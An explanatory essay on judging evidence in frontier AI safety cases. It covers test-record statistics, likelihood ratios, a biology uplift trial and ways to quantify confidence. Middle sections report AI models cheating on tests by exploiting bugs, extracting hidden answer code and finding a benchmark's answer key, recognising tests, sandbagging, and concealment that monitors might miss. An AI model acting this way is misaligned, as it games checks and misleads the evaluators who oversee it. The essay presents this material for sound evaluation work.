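Suppose the chatbot has failed 200 tasks in planning laboratory work. That might be enough to let fifty vetted biologists use it for a month, since the developer would know who they were and could end the trial. It would be far from enough for a public release. The evidence needed also depends on how strong the claim is. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is below a stated percentage. The same evidence can justify more confidence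 in the second claim, because it is weaker.

Evidence can be plentiful and relevant without being sufficient, though people often confuse sufficiency with quantity. A developer can add a thousand quiz questions to a thousand similar ones and learn almost nothing new. A virology quiz is relevant to a claim about pathogens because a model that knew no virology would be little help, but the result may change a sensible evaluator's mind only slightly.

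### From a test score to a claim about use

"The model failed these tasks" is a record of what happened. "The model cannot do this in use" also covers prompts that nobody tried and people whom the developer has never met. To get from the record to the claim, a developer has to establish several further things:

- The model failed because it lacks the ability, rather than because of a bad prompt, missing tools or a deliberately poor performance.
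- The tasks represent everything that matters to the claim.
- Users will not have anything important that the testers lacked, such as better software, more attempts or expertise of their own.
- The model behaves in use as it behaved in the tests.

If the chatbot completes a dangerous task once, evaluators need no argument about transfer to conclude that it can do that task under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret because it shows only that one attempt did not work.

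A developer can partly make up for this by testing under conditions more dangerous than real use, for example by switching off the safety filters and having experts write the prompts. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a test can support an upper limit on the danger in use. The developer then has to show that the test was harsher in the ways that matter. A test with the filters off could still understate the danger if its prompts were clumsier than those in real use.

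### What a clean record can show

Suppose the developer runs the chatbot through 3,000 test conversations and none produces a dangerous answer. If the true chance of a dangerous answer is p, the chance of a clean record in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 3,000 tests, that is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so 1 in 1,000 is the 95% upper bound.

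Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication and might conclude that their procedure carried no risk of one.

At a million uses a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 dangerous answers every day. This figure is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when people use it in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information about the event instead. The bound is most useful to evaluators for checking how much a developer can claim from the clean record alone.

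One dangerous answer in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. That is a modest statistical change, but the answer itself might reveal a serious flaw.

### Very rare failures

A figure often quoted for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this with the 3/n rule, an operator would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years.

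*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by calculating the chance that a system will keep working. It assumes that failures occur at a constant average rate and that the observer starts out knowing nothing about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of surviving another thousand. For a 50% chance of surviving a billion more hours, it would need a billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years. The 3/n rule requires three times as many hours because it sets a standard of 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit.

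Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough for aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Seeing one failure would take more than 1.1 million years on average with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

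Chatbots differ in that a test takes seconds or minutes and a developer can run thousands in parallel. Butler and Finelli accept that testing becomes more practical when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can process them quickly. In their example, a system that handles one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A chatbot developer could plausibly run three million conversations, and if none showed a failure, the bound on the failure rate would drop to one in a million. But the developer would have to check three million answers and show that the conversations resemble real ones.

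### The assumptions behind the numbers

The most important assumption is that the tests resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs to be statistically representative of the inputs the system will receive in operation, and note that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Three thousand polite questions from the developer's staff may be very weak evidence of how the system will respond to someone who spends a week rephrasing a forbidden request.

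The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 runs are thirty scenarios repeated a hundred times each, and the scenario largely determines whether the chatbot gives a dangerous answer, the developer has closer to thirty independent tests, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

The bound also assumes that every failure is detected. If an automatic grader misses half of the dangerous answers, 3,000 tests with no recorded failures support a bound of only 1 in 500. This is a real possibility in biology, where a grader may need considerable expertise to tell a useful protocol from a plausible but broken one.

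Finally, the system must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that repairing one fault can introduce another, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the system for a long time without a new failure. A developer who retrains the chatbot after finding a dangerous answer has made a different model, and needs a separate argument to rely on the old model's record. The failed conversations are also a poor test of the repair, because the developer has just trained the model to pass them.

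### How far a result should change a belief

Most safety cases for AI contain a handful of different tests rather than thousands of random trials from real use, so confirmation theory, the study of how far evidence supports a claim, is more useful for judging them. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

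Suppose an evaluator is 70% sure that a chatbot lacks a dangerous capability, and the chatbot then fails a test of it. A model without the capability would fail 95% of the time, while a model with it would fail 50% of the time, perhaps because the test is hard to understand. Before the test, the chance that the chatbot would lack the capability and fail was 0.70 × 0.95, or 0.665. The chance that it would have the capability and fail was 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15. After the test, the evaluator should therefore be 0.665/(0.665 + 0.15), or about 82%, sure that the chatbot lacks the capability.

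If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, the same failure should raise the belief to about 98%. The chatbot's score is the same in both cases, but in the second case the test better separates capable models from incapable ones.

| Chance that a capable model fails | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the failure, starting at 70% | Belief after the failure, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
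| 95% | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 82% | 45% |
| 5% | 19 | 98% | 89% |

An evaluator who was 95% confident in the claim before running the test in the top row would still be 95% confident afterwards, and might wrongly credit the test for that confidence. This is why *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's method, does not measure the weight of evidence by how probable the claim is given that evidence. The evidence must also discriminate between the claim and a counterclaim. Barrett's team asked a similar question when it rated Google DeepMind's tests on a verbal scale.

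Developers seldom report the chance that a capable model would fail the test. Evaluators can estimate this by giving the test to a model or person known to have the capability. If skilled biologists fail half the time, the chatbot's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Without such a comparison, the likelihood ratio is mostly the evaluator's opinion, and so is the starting belief. Trying several starting beliefs, as in the table, shows how much the verdict depends on them.

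### Why overlapping tests add less

Suppose the developer runs another test that a capable model would fail 50% of the time. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, a second failure raises the belief that the model lacks the capability from 82% to 89%. If the second test only rewords the first, the belief stays at 82%.

Most pairs of tests are in between. A capable model that failed the first test might have a 90% chance of failing the second, because both tests use the same awkward software, while an incapable model would have a 99% chance. The evaluator's belief that the model is incapable then rises only to about 83%. Five unrelated tests of this modest quality would raise it to 98%, the same as the single good test, but the developer would have to show that they were unrelated.

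Software engineers learned by experiment to distrust the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which researchers ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one explanation: some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Tests of an AI model can share a weakness in the same way. Nine tests that depend on the model noticing the same configuration file will probably give the evaluator misleading results on the same occasions.

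### A trial in a biology laboratory

The best direct evidence on the chatbot claim comes from a randomised trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 77 participants language models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the researchers assessed the results without knowing who had used a language model.

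The main outcome was completing a core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. A developer could quote this result to argue that the models did not help.

The other results make that reading doubtful. People with language models did numerically better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, one of those four tasks, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without language models. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models making novices somewhat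 less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. It would therefore give a non-significant result about 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. Judged only by whether the difference was significant, the result favours no effect over a doubling by a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. An evaluator who began with even odds between the two should now put about 60% on no effect.

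The trial is better evidence against very large effects. Hong and colleagues say that it probably rules out an average improvement of more than 2.6 times per task. That offers some reassurance to an evaluator who is worried only about a tenfold increase, but one who considers any doubling unacceptable cannot rely on this trial. The figure also applies to separate tasks. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry a project through from start to finish, so the 2.6 limit does not apply directly to a complete attack.

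### What the trial supports about newer models

Participants used the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, which made the conditions harsher than ordinary use. The conditions were milder in other respects, because the novices had only four hours of training in using language models and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

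A developer who cites the trial as evidence about a newer model must also argue that the newer model would help novices no more than the old ones did. The trial's results are a reason to doubt this. Participants struggled with molecular cloning partly because the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A better model could avoid these mistakes, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already make fewer of them.

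Some of the trial's results also support the developer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used language models more did not do better at cell culture. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, a model that knows more biology might add little. The trial suggests that it is but does not establish it, and heavier users may have asked more because they were having more trouble.

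The developer could test the connection between the old result and the new model without repeating the whole trial, by giving the new model the cloning problems that the old models got wrong. If the new model still produced wrong sequences, the developer could be more confident that the old result applied to it. If it solved the problems, the developer would lose one of the main reasons to expect a similar result and would need a new study with novices.

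### When the score depends on how to count cheating

Hong and colleagues could at least agree on what counted as success. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had more trouble doing so when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts.

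| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and each treatment of cheating measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks by permitted methods. This could be too lenient for an inability argument, because the model might have completed some tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with work it may not have been able to do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

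Whether this test provides enough evidence depends on the decision. It can support a decision that depends on whether the time horizon is above a low limit such as two hours, since even the lowest interval starts at five hours, but not one that depends on whether the horizon is above or below 50 hours.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The scores are evidence about this model, while the trend is better regarded as a starting belief, because only measurement can show whether a model has broken sharply from it. METR's conclusion may well be right, but the trend is weakest as evidence when a model is unexpectedly capable, which is when an evaluation matters most.

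### Models that recognise tests

A model may cheat because it has recognised that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe one such case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model inferred from the style of the questions that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. Its score reflected research skill, but not the kind the benchmark's designers wanted to measure.

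A model that recognises a test can also deliberately score below its ability (sandbagging). In a test of behaviour, it might follow the rules only because it has inferred that someone is checking.

Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models classify transcripts from tests and from real conversations. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family.

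These scores show an ability, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often models use it unprompted or act on the result. Some of the apparent skill may come from the style of the transcripts. Every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the researchers had to correct for this.

Other work comes closer to showing a change in behaviour. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic examined a model's internal representations and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. When OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, covert misbehaviour increased, which suggests that some of the good behaviour in those tests depended on the model treating them as tests.

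### Why more testing does not solve this

An average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently when a request looks like a test. One model might refuse every dangerous request that looks like a test and grant every one that looks like ordinary use, while another refuses half of each kind. Over an equal mixture, both refuse 50% of requests, and Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that no procedure that reports only such an average can tell them apart. Most safety tests are even less suited to detecting the difference, because they contain only requests that look like tests.

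The direction of the difference between tests and use also matters. In one of the paper's invented examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer's limit is 10%. If being in a test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in use, so it exceeds the limit even though it appeared to meet it comfortably in testing.

Likelihood ratios show how sandbagging weakens an inability argument. The evaluator in the earlier example was 70% sure that the chatbot lacked a capability. If there were a 10% chance that a capable chatbot would recognise the tests and fail them on purpose, it would fail at least 10% of the time however good the tests were, and the evaluator could never be more than about 96% sure that the chatbot lacked the capability. Repeating the tests would not help, since the chatbot would recognise them again.

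A developer can reduce this doubt by building tests from real material, measuring how easily models recognise them as tests, and comparing behaviour on the same tasks in test-like and ordinary settings. But some scenarios, such as an elaborate exercise in which a model discovers a plot to shut it down, have no ordinary version to compare against. Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave a claim that depends on such a scenario undetermined, which for an evaluator means the developer has not yet established it.

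METR regarded GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as a good sign about OpenAI's monitoring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. This inference seems weak, since monitors that catch clumsy concealment might still miss careful concealment. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It concludes that the usual pre-release testing cannot settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

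### The case against relying on black-box tests

In a black-box test, the tester sees a system's inputs and outputs but not how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that such tests can't by themselves support highly critical decisions, because too many would be needed and they rest on assumptions that are too demanding. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

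Aircraft makers get around this by examining the design. If engineers thoroughly understand a system and have good reason to think it contains no faults, they need testing mainly to support that belief. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand current AI this well, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. They would therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can catch its errors.

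Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million on the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose the chatbot is used a million times a day and one in a million dangerous answers leads to such an event. To show by testing alone that the risk was below the limit, the developer would need about 11 billion tests, all representative of real use, without a single dangerous answer. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and a developer would have no easy way to measure it.

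### Asking less of testing

An inability claim can avoid part of this burden. An aircraft fault may appear only under a rare combination of conditions, but a capability usually appears more consistently. If the chatbot could reliably plan the relevant procedure, a few dozen well-designed attempts by experts would probably reveal it. The developer can then rely on the quality of these attempts instead of running billions of random conversations.

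This works best when the model is far from having the capability. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a few dozen tests will probably show no successes, but a user who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one. The user would also have to recognise the successful answer, which a novice often can't do. So the developer should explain why rare successes would not help the people named in the claim.

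Diverse evidence can help too, but it has limits. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product with a clean test record from a developer whose earlier products had all been successful. Together, the two kinds of evidence justify more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more. An observer who starts out ignorant and sees n successes in a row should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After five safe models, the probability that the sixth is safe is therefore about 86%, assuming it resembles the others.

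Bloomfield and Rushby are more optimistic about systems that engineers understand. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. They combine this with staged release, in which the developer needs confidence only for the next stage. A new aircraft system that must be safe for a billion hours over its lifetime might operate for only 100,000 hours in its first year. With 95% confidence that the system has no faults, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could be enough for that year, and each year's record would help justify the next year's operation.

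A chatbot developer can't simply apply the tenfold multiplier, because it depends on understanding the system in a way that Bloomfield and Rushby think AI doesn't allow. The multiplier could apply to a conventional safeguard around the model, such as an access control. But the developer should be careful about multiplying failure rates when it adds safeguards. Butler and Finelli describe program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but the true rate could be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. A request worded to get past the chatbot's training may also get past a filter built on a similar model, for the same reason.

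Bloomfield and Rushby report that the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to staged release when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. He also points out that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that they do, but consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable at every stage. For the chatbot, the people exposed would include potential victims of a pathogen, who never agreed to take part.

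A small release also gives the developer little evidence about how the people excluded from it would use the chatbot. If only vetted biologists have access for the first month, perhaps none of them wants to make a weapon, and a million harmless conversations would reveal almost nothing about someone who does. The developer would learn more by paying skilled testers to spend that month trying to misuse the chatbot.

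## How confident an evaluator must be before accepting

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want a finished safety case to deliver two separate judgements: how safe the system is claimed to be, and how far an evaluator should believe that claim. The claim for an aircraft system might be that it fails critically less than once in a billion hours. If an evaluator is 95% confident in each of many such claims, about one in twenty should turn out to be false.

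In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to explain the difference between a claim and confidence in it. "It will be sunny tomorrow" is a claim about the weather. If the forecaster has been wrong one time in twenty, a listener can be 95% confident in the forecast, and that figure describes how reliable the forecaster's methods are.

A very strong claim does little to reassure an evaluator who doubts it. Suppose the chatbot's developer claims that the yearly chance of a serious attack with the chatbot's help is below 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator is 95% sure of this. If the claim is false, the chance might be as high as 1 in 100. The evaluator's overall estimate is then up to 0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100, or about 6 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the possibility that the claim is false. If the developer strengthened the claim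 to 1 in a million and the evaluator stayed 95% sure, the estimate would only fall to about 5 in 10,000.

### A simple threshold

Let p be the chance that the system is unsafe, given everything the evaluator has read. Approving a safe system brings a gain G, approving an unsafe one brings a loss C, and rejecting either brings nothing. Approval is worthwhile on average if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × C, that is, if p is below G/(G + C).

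If a wrong approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the evaluator has to be about 99.9% sure that the system is safe before approving it. The expected harm outweighs the expected benefit once the probability that the system is unsafe exceeds 1/1,001.

| Loss from a wrong approval, as a multiple of the gain from a right one | Highest acceptable chance that the system is unsafe |
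|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

An evaluator who suspects that a model might fail tests on purpose may never get past 96% confidence, however many tests the developer runs. Under this decision model, that evaluator should approve only if the harm from a wrong approval would be less than about 24 times the benefit of a right one.

Under this model, an evaluator who believes that nearly all chatbots are harmless could be 99.9% sure that a new one is harmless before opening its safety case, and would then accept the case even if it were blank. That would remove the burden of proof from the developer. Background beliefs can count, but the developer should put them in the case, where other people can challenge them.

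### What the threshold leaves out

Evaluators can usually ask for more evidence instead of rejecting a system for good. Suppose the chatbot will be useful for two years, and two more months of testing would show for certain whether it is safe. Approving it now gains only those two months, a twelfth of the total benefit. The loss from a wrong approval is then 12,000 times the gain from not waiting, and the limit falls to about 0.008%. Real tests seldom settle a question completely, so the true limit would be between 0.008% and the earlier limit.

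The loss also depends on whether anyone can undo the decision. If monitoring would let the developer withdraw the chatbot in time to prevent 90% of the harm, the loss would drop from 1,000 times the gain to 100 times, and the limit would rise to 1%. The developer would then have to support its claim that monitoring works that well. It could not make this claim about a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because it could not recall the copies.

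The acceptable risk also depends on whose losses the evaluator counts. Suppose a release is worth £10 million to the developer and, for simplicity, the same to society. An accident would cost society £10 billion, but the developer would pay only £100 million of that. A committee that considered only the company's money would approve the release at any risk below 9%, while the limit for society is 0.1%. Both limits come from the same formula, so the committee could approve a release that is too risky for society without anyone being dishonest.

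Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerability of risk a social and political question that requires analysing who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. They also note that people tolerate some kinds of death less than others, and cite one judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. A single number for the loss doesn't show these choices, so the evaluator should say who chose the number.

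The formula also treats each approval separately. An evaluator who approves 50 systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, has about a 5% chance of approving at least one unsafe system. If someone assigns an unlimited loss to human extinction, the acceptable risk falls to zero and no case can pass. The formula is most useful for losses that people can compare, even roughly, with the benefits.

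### Critical systems and critical decisions

Bloomfield and Rushby advise evaluators to assess how critical both the system and the decision are. A system is critical if its failure could do great harm, and a decision is critical if much depends on getting that particular decision right. They also advise evaluators to ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed it, and whether recovery would be possible.

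Critical systems and critical decisions often go together, but not always. A model that might help people make pathogens is a critical system, but letting five vetted researchers test it for a week on an isolated computer is a much less critical decision than publishing its weights. A decision about a low-risk system can also be critical. If a regulator accepts a new kind of test for a harmless shopping assistant, fifty other developers may use the same test, some of them for models that could do serious damage.

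Established industries grade systems by how critical they are. *Assurance 2.0* cites Safety Integrity Levels, which run from 1 to 4, and Design Assurance Levels for aircraft, which run from E to A, as examples. A higher grade requires more rigorous work. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

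A higher grade also requires different methods, not just more effort. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the confidence needed can differ by orders of magnitude between everyday and critical systems, and that the methods used for everyday systems do not scale up. A light form of assurance may suit a home fridge, but not a system that could do serious harm.

### How doubts add up

Most safety cases depend on several claims, and the evaluator's confidence that all of them are true is usually lower than their confidence in any one. For example, if a case needs five independent claims and the evaluator is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

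If an evaluator is 95% sure of each of five claims, how sure they can be of all five depends on how much the doubts overlap. At worst, each claim is false in a different 5% of the situations the evaluator considers possible. At least one claim is then false in 25% of them, so the evaluator can be only 75% sure of all five. At best, all five claims are false in the same 5% of situations, and the evaluator can be 95% sure of the whole set. If the claims are independent, the figure is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

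These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. For n required claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, confidence that all of them are true is at least c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the lowest individual confidence. The lower bound is also called the "sum of doubts", because it is 100% minus the sum of the doubts about each claim. It holds however the claims are related.

| Required claims, each held at 95% | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
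|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

To guarantee 99.9% confidence in a case with five equally doubtful claims, the evaluator would need 99.98% confidence in each. A quicker test is to look at the least certain key claim, because confidence in the whole case can't be higher than confidence in that claim. If the evaluator is only 98% sure of it, they can't be 99.9% sure of the case, however good the rest of the argument is.

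All of these figures describe confidence in the argument, and the system may still be safe even if a claim is false. So if the conclusion follows from the five claims, the evaluator should be at least 75% sure of the top claim. The evaluator can be more than 95% sure, but only with a reason from outside the argument.

### An example from frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied these rules to part of a published template for a cyber misuse case. An inability argument cannot easily cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the template relies on a plan for withdrawing the model. The claim is that the developer will detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three parts:

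- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day
- the developer revises the safety case within five days of detection
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false

For illustration, the team assumed confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in these three claims given their evidence, along with some doubt about the reasoning that connected them. Adding up the doubts left a confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gave about 20%.

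The team then worked backwards from a target of 95% overall confidence. Seven components of the fragment needed a confidence figure, and the evaluator would need about 99.3% in each by either method. The full case is much larger than this fragment, and 95% may be too low for the most serious harms. At the 99.9% threshold, the evaluator would need nearly 99.99% in each component. The team doubted that anyone could reach even 99.3% on questions about uncertain future events.

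These results show how little doubt is acceptable at each step of an argument. They come from invented inputs and cover only one kind of argument, in which every claim is required, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of how often a real developer's withdrawal plan would fail. The team suggests that independent lines of argument for the same claim might help.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the inputs less subjective. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, though it could still produce the same wrong estimate each time. They consider the approach worth further investigation.

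Under Assurance 2.0, a developer must assess the risk from a residual doubt before accepting it. Suppose the doubt is whether monitoring would catch a new attack in time. The developer would have to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody can yet describe, but it added monitoring because it could not make that estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to limit the damage and recover, whatever the attack turns out to be.

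They conclude that quantifying confidence is hard, but that trying to do so can improve a case. For example, a developer can use the figures to choose which doubts to tackle first, by comparing how much each lowers overall confidence with the effort needed to resolve it.

### NASA's study of confidence calculations

Researchers have also proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian networks, which diagram how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from a lack of information. The last used weighted averages.

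Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked example for each of the twelve techniques, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuited to this test.

In one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, a system has 21 hazards, and there is good evidence that the developer has dealt with each. The technique gives the safety claim a score of 0.80 for sufficient support. When they changed the evidence on one hazard to count heavily against safety, the score fell only to 0.77. The technique still rated the argument acceptable because the other 20 hazards masked the bad result.

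They then merged nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one. The score fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence stayed the same. The way an engineer chose to divide up the list of hazards affected the score more than evidence of danger did.

Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced that 85% to 0.1%, the result was still 86.4%. Someone using this technique could therefore have almost no confidence in the hazard list and still be fairly confident that the system was safe.

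A third technique judged a list of hazards partly by whether the person who checked it was independent and whether there was "information on the competency of the personnel". The second criterion required only that this information exist, so two incompetent engineers could get top marks if they worked separately and someone had documented their incompetence.

There was also little evidence that any of the techniques worked in practice. For most, the developers offered only an example with a plausible answer. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, whose judgements typically differed from the technique's results by about one step on a five-point scale. However, the team used the same data to set up and test the technique. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts after showing them a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and eight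 were neutral, but nobody measured whether it did.

Few of the papers explained how to turn a result into a decision. With an acceptance threshold, an evaluator whose calculation gives 80% can at least tell whether that is enough. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. They proposed checking whether different people get similar results for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

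Graydon and Holloway accept that a counterexample shows only that a technique can fail, not how often it will fail in ordinary use. They also do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. But they place the burden of proof on the people proposing a technique, much as a regulator places it on a developer.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say the new method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* avoids these counterexamples. Their main reply is that evaluators should check the logic of a case and resolve its defeaters before calculating anything. An evaluator with 0.1% confidence in the hazard list would reject the argument at that stage. A bad result would also stop the review then, so twenty good results could not hide it.

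They also no longer recommend the sum of doubts or simple multiplication for general use. Both give very low confidence figures for large arguments and take little account of how the claims are related. In the new method, the calculation depends on why the author divided a claim into parts.

Using different methods to address the same worry can raise confidence. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and an independent analysis gives 90%. The remaining doubts are 5% and 10%, so the chance that both methods miss the problem is 0.5%, and the combined confidence is 99.5%.

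When each part of a safety case covers a different situation, the evaluator averages the confidence in each part, weighted by that situation's share of the risk. If three situations carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in the corresponding parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, the overall confidence is 90.5%.

**When each step depends on the one before**, the evaluator estimates the confidence in each step assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, then multiplies these confidences. Simple multiplication is therefore the right method for the withdrawal plan in Barrett and colleagues' example, and Bloomfield and Rushby apply it there. The plan's three steps have confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% once the doubts about the supporting reasoning are included, which gives about 22%.

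An evaluator should question the rule for combining confidence in separate claims at least as closely as the confidence figures. In one example, three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% give a combined confidence of anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the evaluator thinks the claims are related.

The averaging rule suits cases where exactly one of several situations will arise. It can overstate confidence when a system must handle all of them. If a chatbot has to resist three kinds of misuse throughout its life, and the evaluator is 90% sure that it resists each one, the average is 90%, but the evaluator may be only 70% sure that it resists all three.

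The rule for independent methods can also give an odd result. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by the evaluator's confidence that the two methods are independent and adequate together. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%. Testing alone had already given the evaluator 95%, and a second analysis that found nothing wrong shouldn't lower that. Elsewhere, they give a safer rule for claims that may overlap, which is to use the higher figure.

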